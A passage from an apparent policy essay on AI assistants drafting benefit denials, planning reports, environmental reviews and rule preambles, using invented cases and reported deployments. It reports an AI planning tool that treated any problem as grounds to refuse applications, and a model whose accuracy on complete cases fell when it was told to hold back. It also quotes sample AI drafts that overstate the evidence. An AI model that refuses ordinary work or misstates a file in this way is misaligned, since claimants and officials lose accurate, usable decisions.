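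Officials will quickly learn to leave out the remark about the article. An assistant given only "refuse, two spaces short" will write the letter, because nothing in that one file would give it a reason to object. To detect the problem, someone would have to compare the council's decisions on similar cafés.

Finally, an official might ask for 500 denial letters, ready to sign within the hour. That leaves about seven seconds per letter, while even a ten-minute review of each would take 83 hours. The assistant should first ask whether anyone has already decided the cases. If officials reviewed them last week and recorded their findings, the hour is needed only for signing, and the assistant can write the letters immediately.

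The kind of case also matters. If all 500 people applied after a fixed closing date, checking the dates settles nearly everything, and the official could sensibly examine only the exceptions and a random sample. Where the law allows full automation, the agency could issue these decisions automatically and say so. But if the 500 are disputed claims like the pay-cut case, nobody can judge them in an hour.

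In that situation the assistant can still prepare the files, put the unresolved facts at the top of each, and separate the claims that look ready to approve. It should tell the official how little time the plan leaves, and record its concern if the official goes ahead. It should leave "I have considered your evidence" out of every letter. If it can also send the letters, it should decline to send any that an official has not individually approved. If the approvals then arrive seven seconds apart, it should stop and ask whether the official is reading the letters.

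## Three drafts worked through: a benefit denial, a permit and a regulatory finding

How much an assistant should ask depends on the decision and on what the file already settles. The unemployment appeal below and the state rule it applies are invented.

### A misconduct denial

A warehouse dismissed a worker for lateness, and the state refused him unemployment benefits. He appealed. In this state, lateness counts as misconduct if the worker knew his job was at risk and could have arrived on time.

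The employer alleges in its letter that it gave three written warnings, but the file holds only two, dated 3 February and 10 March. The worker accepts the first. He disputes the second, saying his manager moved the start of his shift the night before. He was late again on 14 April, and the employer dismissed him the next day. After a telephone hearing, the official types "draft a denial for misconduct".

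A general chatbot might well write the denial immediately. When Afane and colleagues withheld facts from Colorado cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of them, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Newer models probably do better, but this official has also told the model which outcome she wants. The draft might include this passage:

> The claimant received three written warnings for lateness but continued to disregard the employer's reasonable expectations. After carefully considering all the evidence, I find that the claimant was discharged for misconduct.

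The passage treats the employer's count as a fact and leaves out the dispute about March.

A better assistant first tells the official that it can find only two warnings, on pages 8 and 11, and asks whether the employer produced the third at the hearing. It also asks what the official found about the shift change and what decided the case.

She replies that the employer's witness could not find the third warning. She did not believe the worker about the shift, because the manager denied changing it and the roster showed the usual start time. The worker had admitted oversleeping on 14 April.

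The assistant then opens the roster and finds a problem. The employer printed it on 6 March, so it could not show a change made on the evening of 9 March. The official looks again and drops the roster as a ground. She still believes the manager, partly because the worker signed the March warning without mentioning any change. The assistant now writes:

> Your employer dismissed you for arriving late on 14 April, after written warnings on 3 February and 10 March. Your employer mentioned a third warning but did not produce it, so I have not relied on it. You said your manager changed your shift the night before the March warning. I did not accept this, because your manager denied it and you did not mention it when you signed the warning. You told me you overslept on 14 April. You knew your job was at risk, and you could have arrived on time.

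The outcome is the same, but the worker now knows which point to dispute. If he still has a text message from his manager about the shift, he can see that it matters.

The assistant also leaves a short note in the record, which the official can see and correct:

> The employer alleged three warnings. The file contains two (pages 8 and 11), and the official did not rely on the third. The assistant flagged that the roster (page 14) predates the alleged shift change, and the official relied instead on the manager's evidence and the signed warning. She gave her findings before the assistant drafted the reasons.

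This might take her four minutes, two to answer the questions and two to check the roster. If all 30 of her appeals that week needed the same, she would spend two hours on it. Most would need less, and if she had typed her findings at the start, only the roster problem would have been left to discuss.

It would take much longer if she had forgotten to ask about the shift at the hearing, because she would have to go back to both the worker and the employer, which could take a week. The checklist method that Afane and colleagues tested treats a conflict between the two on a deciding point as a critical gap, but an official who has heard both sides can close it by choosing whom to believe.

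### A file that needs no questions

Suppose the next claimant needed $2,500 in wages over a set period to qualify. Records from two employers add up to $1,940. The claimant accepts both figures but thinks the minimum is unfair. The official types "dismiss, wages below minimum".

The assistant should add up the wages, confirm the rule and write the letter. The official has given a ground, the file supports it, and nobody disputes the facts. A one-line note above the draft is enough: "Wages checked against pages 2 and 3."

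Assistants can easily hold back too often. When Afane and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to hold back if facts were missing, its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. An agency that tests its assistant only on incomplete files would miss this problem.

Some drafting work barely involves the decision. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Work Before the Work* describes a tool that a developer at Idaho National Laboratory built in about a week and a half. It writes project descriptions for "categorical exclusions", which cover types of projects that normally need no detailed environmental study. Writing these descriptions was the slowest step, and they followed predictable patterns. Asking officials for their grounds would add nothing here. They only need to check that the description covers the whole project, because a larger project might not qualify.

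### What changes with a permit

A benefit denial mainly affects one claimant, but a permit also affects the neighbours. Approving a permit can do as much harm as refusing one, so an approval needs reasons just as much.

In *R (Manby) v Hackney* (2026), the High Court in London cancelled permission for a rear extension to a house. According to the law firm Tughans' *45 Degrees of separation*, the council's guidance was that extensions should not cross a line drawn at 45 degrees from the centre of the neighbour's nearest ground-floor window. The officer's report called the rule relevant but did not address whether the extension complied or whether a breach mattered.

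This case did not involve AI, but a language model could easily make the same mistake, because a paragraph that names the right policy looks finished.

In another invented application, an extension would project 3.5 metres, and its side wall would stand 2.1 metres along from the centre of the neighbour's dining-room window. A 45-degree line drawn on the plan from the centre of that window would be 2.1 metres out when it reached the side wall, so the extension would cross it by 1.4 metres. The officer types "draft approval, no significant impact on neighbours".

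The assistant should give the measurement and ask why the breach is acceptable. The officer, who has visited the site, answers that a two-metre wall already blocks most of the light from that side. The report can now include the rule, the breach and the reason for allowing it. If the assistant cannot read the distance reliably from a scanned plan, it should leave the figure blank for the officer to measure.

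The council must also be able to enforce the conditions it attaches. An inspector can check whether the applicant has complied with "no building work before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m.", but not with "the applicant shall minimise disturbance during construction". For each condition it drafts, the assistant should be able to tell the officer how an inspector would detect a breach.

The Local Government Association's *The essentials* lists what an English planning officer's report needs, including the relevant policies, the issues the public raised, an analysis and a recommendation. An assistant can fill in much of this from the file. The officer's time matters most in the part of the analysis called the "planning balance", weighing a proposal's benefits against its harms.

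### AI in English planning offices

England's main test of this division of labour is PlanAssist, which the government developed with Google and the AI company Faculty. It is for householder applications, such as extensions and loft conversions, which make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications a year. According to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the tool sorts applications, summarises the key information and gives officers an initial assessment. A qualified officer must approve every assessment. The government aims to cut the average wait from eight weeks to four.

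In *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a blog post from England's housing ministry (MHCLG), the president of the architects' institute reports that 80% of practices had significant delays because of planning backlogs, and more than 10% had abandoned projects.

Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, a Google DeepMind post, report early results in which PlanAssist cut assessment times by up to 58%. GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) reports that trials are expanding to 12 more councils, slightly more than the government had planned in June. The 58% figure is a best case, and it does not measure whether officers catch the tool's mistakes. Neighbours normally get 21 days to comment, which leaves about a week of a four-week target for everything else.

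The ministry promises that officers will still weigh the impact on homes and communities. But Faculty's chief executive describes the tool as giving officers "clear recommendations", and a recommendation to approve already includes a judgement about the impact on neighbours. This hardly matters for an extension that meets every rule and attracts no objections, and the recommendation saves time. If a neighbour has objected, the tool should prompt the officer for a view of that objection before showing its own assessment.

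A different planning tool seems to have leaned the other way, towards refusal. *AI planning tool had ‘personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026) reports what Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, told a London Assembly committee in October. Kiely had advised an unnamed company that was bidding for the government contract. After its tool had processed three or four applications, he concluded that it looked for any problem and treated it as a reason to refuse. The company told him, "Oh, it will learn." Kiely did not suggest that this tool was PlanAssist, and three or four applications are weak evidence of a general tendency.

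Still, his complaint describes the opposite of the mistake in *Manby*, where the Hackney report did not address whether the extension broke the rule. The bidder's tool apparently did not assess whether breaking a rule mattered. Officers have to answer both questions, so an assistant's draft should address them separately.

The government has also given every English council a tool called Extract, which turns old planning maps and documents into data. It expects the tool to save the average council about 255 hours of work. A misread conservation area boundary could affect every later application near the line, though Extract otherwise seems safer than PlanAssist because it makes no recommendations. A person should check each of these boundaries once, before anyone relies on it.

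Applicants and objectors also use AI. The surveyors' body RICS warns of invented legal authorities in planning, although its court examples are not planning cases. An assistant should therefore check the legal authorities that applicants and objectors cite as well as its own.

### Environmental reviews in the United States

The technical evidence for a large project can be too long for any official to read comfortably. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The most detailed of these studies is an environmental impact statement.

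The Department of Energy is funding PermitAI, a set of AI tools for this work, and says four other federal bodies have supplied hundreds of testers. The tools search old reviews, sort public comments and draft sections of new documents. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting* accepts that some of them could help the public as well as agencies, for example by making thousands of old reviews easier to search, but calls for public oversight to keep up.

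The best measurements come from a test that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) ran with OpenAI. Nineteen experts helped design the test, which has 102 drafting tasks based on published impact statements. OpenAI (2026) reports that coding agents using models such as GPT-5 could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) adds that the systems still need human oversight.

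That saving is useful, and current models should do better than GPT-5. But it is far smaller than the drop in approval times "from months to weeks" that OpenAI expects, since drafting is only one part of a review. The experts also gave the agents the relevant documents, which a real official would first have to find. OpenAI warns that models may not point out incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless told to. An agency can put that instruction in the tool, so that a draft on groundwater begins with a line such as "The newest well survey in this file is from 2014."

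*How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Seven County* (2025) that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an impact statement. Agencies therefore have less reason to use a model to add pages as legal protection.

But a court that defers to an agency can still reject a poorly explained decision. ELR's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026) summarises a February 2026 ruling on an oil project in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management had approved the project and issued hundreds of drilling permits. Environmental groups won their challenge, partly because of how the bureau had ruled out alternatives such as slower drilling. An assistant that drafts the discussion of alternatives in a review should ask the official why each one fails.

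Outsiders may also get fewer chances to catch mistakes before a permit takes effect. According to Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*, the same bureau has stopped sending some draft impact statements out for public comment, a step that had been standard for 46 years. If a model misreads a groundwater study in one of those drafts, the error may go unnoticed outside the bureau until someone sues.

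### Public comments on a rule

A rule binds everyone it covers, so American agencies normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before they adopt it. They give their reasons for the final rule in a preamble. Courts expect the preamble to answer significant objections, meaning those that, if correct, would give the agency a reason to change the rule.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce ozone pollution from 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. The Court thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to give a real answer.

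The number of people who make a point matters much less. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) write that the substance of each distinct argument is what matters under the law, and that agencies don't have to consider how many comments they receive. Both used to answer public comments as federal officials, and they note that only a few comments in a very large set may contain information that could improve the rule.

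Some agencies' tools seem to measure sentiment instead. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. This helps officials see the overall reaction, but a comment classed as supportive can still point out a fatal flaw.

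Suppose a safety agency proposes to lower the limit for a workplace dust to 25 micrograms per cubic metre. It receives 8,000 comments, mostly copies of two form letters. One engineer supports the lower limit, but points out that the sampling device named in the rule cannot measure reliably below 40. A sentiment tool would file this comment under "supports". A model that drafts the preamble might then write:

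> The agency has considered comments about measurement and believes that existing methods are adequate.

A better draft would leave the question open:

> One commenter stated that the specified sampler cannot measure reliably below 40 micrograms. [Agency hygienist: is this correct? If so, which sampler can?]

In the unemployment appeal, the official already knew the answers to the assistant's questions. Here the answers may be unknown until an expert investigates, which could take days. If the engineer is right, the agency has to change the rule, and rewording the response will not help.

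CommentNEPA, a tool built for environmental reviews, suits this work better than a sentiment tool. As Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) describe in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, ordinary software controls the sequence of steps, and a language model does only small text tasks, such as listing the concerns in a letter with supporting quotations. The software saves every prompt, input and output, so an official can trace a summary back to the letters behind it. The researchers warn that agencies risk lawsuits and the loss of public trust if AI misconstrues or ignores comments.

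MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a trial in which a tool cut the time needed to analyse responses to an English local plan from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Officers could spend one of the saved hours reading the responses that fit none of the tool's categories, which are the most likely to contain an unexpected objection.

### Expert judgement

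Many regulatory findings depend on scientific judgement, such as how much weight to give an animal study when human data are limited. An AI tool that only screens studies for relevance can still influence the result, because the expert may never see the studies it excludes. The assistant should list the excluded studies with a reason for each, and ask the expert which evidence they based the finding on.

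People outside the EPA have had trouble finding out how it uses such tools. *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), by the public employee advocacy group PEER, describes a request for records about AI in chemical assessments, including screening tools that the agency used for seven chemicals. The EPA withheld its final impact assessments for high-impact AI tools because it considered them part of its internal deliberations, and said it had no records in 13 other categories.

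Agencies need to protect candid advice, but an impact assessment describes how a tool may affect people, and the EPA could probably publish most of that without exposing what individual scientists said to one another. The groups are appealing.

### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) has gone beyond using AI to sort comments. In January 2026, ProPublica reported, based on DOT records and interviews with six of its staff, that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. DOT had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

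The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write a first draft. "We don't even need a very good rule," he said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough."

More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter told them Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and typed in a topic an audience member had suggested. Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. Staff were expected to catch any errors.

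According to another employee, the presenter also called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Much of it is tedious, but courts look there for the agency's reasons. The department should know this better than most, because its own road-safety agency lost the *State Farm* case for leaving out reasons it needed to give.

The main argument for the plan is that it would reduce delay. Complex rules can take years, and people can die while waiting for a needed safety rule. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so without an AI draft there may sometimes be no rule at all. A draft still has to go through White House review and usually public comment. In its AI Action Plan, the government promises to serve the public with "far greater efficiency and effectiveness".

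These are good reasons to let a model write the background sections, compare a draft with existing regulations and check cross-references, but not to let it choose the policy. Thirty days could be enough for a simple rule if experts spend most of that time on the difficult choices, but the staff losses make that harder. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Current models can draft far better than most interns, but they still cannot supply a policy reason that nobody at the department has.

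Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that unless agencies' incentives change, AI may produce better-looking justifications without improving decisions. Caputo, whose optimism Broughel criticises, agrees that agencies need the right incentives. Zerzan's remark that the department was "flooding the zone" suggests that its leaders were rewarding quantity.

### Whether courts would notice

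Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts may overturn rules linked to AI. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, and Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, said people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

On its own, this legal argument is weaker than it sounds. Courts mostly review the reasons an agency gives, and nobody can observe an official's thinking either. A challenger is more likely to win because the agency missed an objection or cited a false source, as HHS seems to have done in *Hennepin County*.

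The law professor Bridget Dooling sees a different problem. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she notes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that AI text can pass undetected. Someone who wants to sue on this ground would not know which rule to challenge. Courts also presume that officials did their jobs properly. She accepts that AI can legitimately help, but calls policy decisions "human terrain".

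Both warnings can be right. Courts may overturn carelessly drafted rules, where the mistakes are visible, and uphold fluent ones even if no official made the policy choices behind them. An agency could reduce both risks by having a named official write down the main policy choices, with a reason for each, before the model drafts the preamble.

### The three kinds of decision compared

| | Benefit denial | Permit | Regulatory finding or rule |
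|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | One claimant, and sometimes an employer | The applicant and the neighbours | Everyone the rule covers, including people who never commented |
| How much discretion exists | Little over the rule, more over whom to believe | A moderate amount, in weighing benefits against harms | A lot, within the statute and the evidence |
| Which error matters most | Treating a missing or disputed fact as settled | Naming a policy without applying it | Leaving a significant objection unanswered |
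| Where human time is best spent | The one or two facts that decide the claim | The site, the contested impact and the conditions | The policy choices, the science and the unusual comments |
| What to disclose | What the tool did with this claimant's file, in the letter | What the tool measured, summarised or recommended, in the officer's report | How the tool sorted comments, screened studies and drafted text, in the preamble |

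A finding that one factory broke a safety rule belongs mostly in the first column, because it depends on facts about one company. If the finding also settles how the agency will interpret the rule in future, it affects other companies too and needs some of the care described in the third column.

Fourie and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from wording to substance. By that standard, a rule whose policy choices came from a model would need the fullest disclosure. If Dooling is right, agencies currently disclose nothing about their use of AI in individual rules, while an applicant for Canadian residence may at least get a disclaimer.
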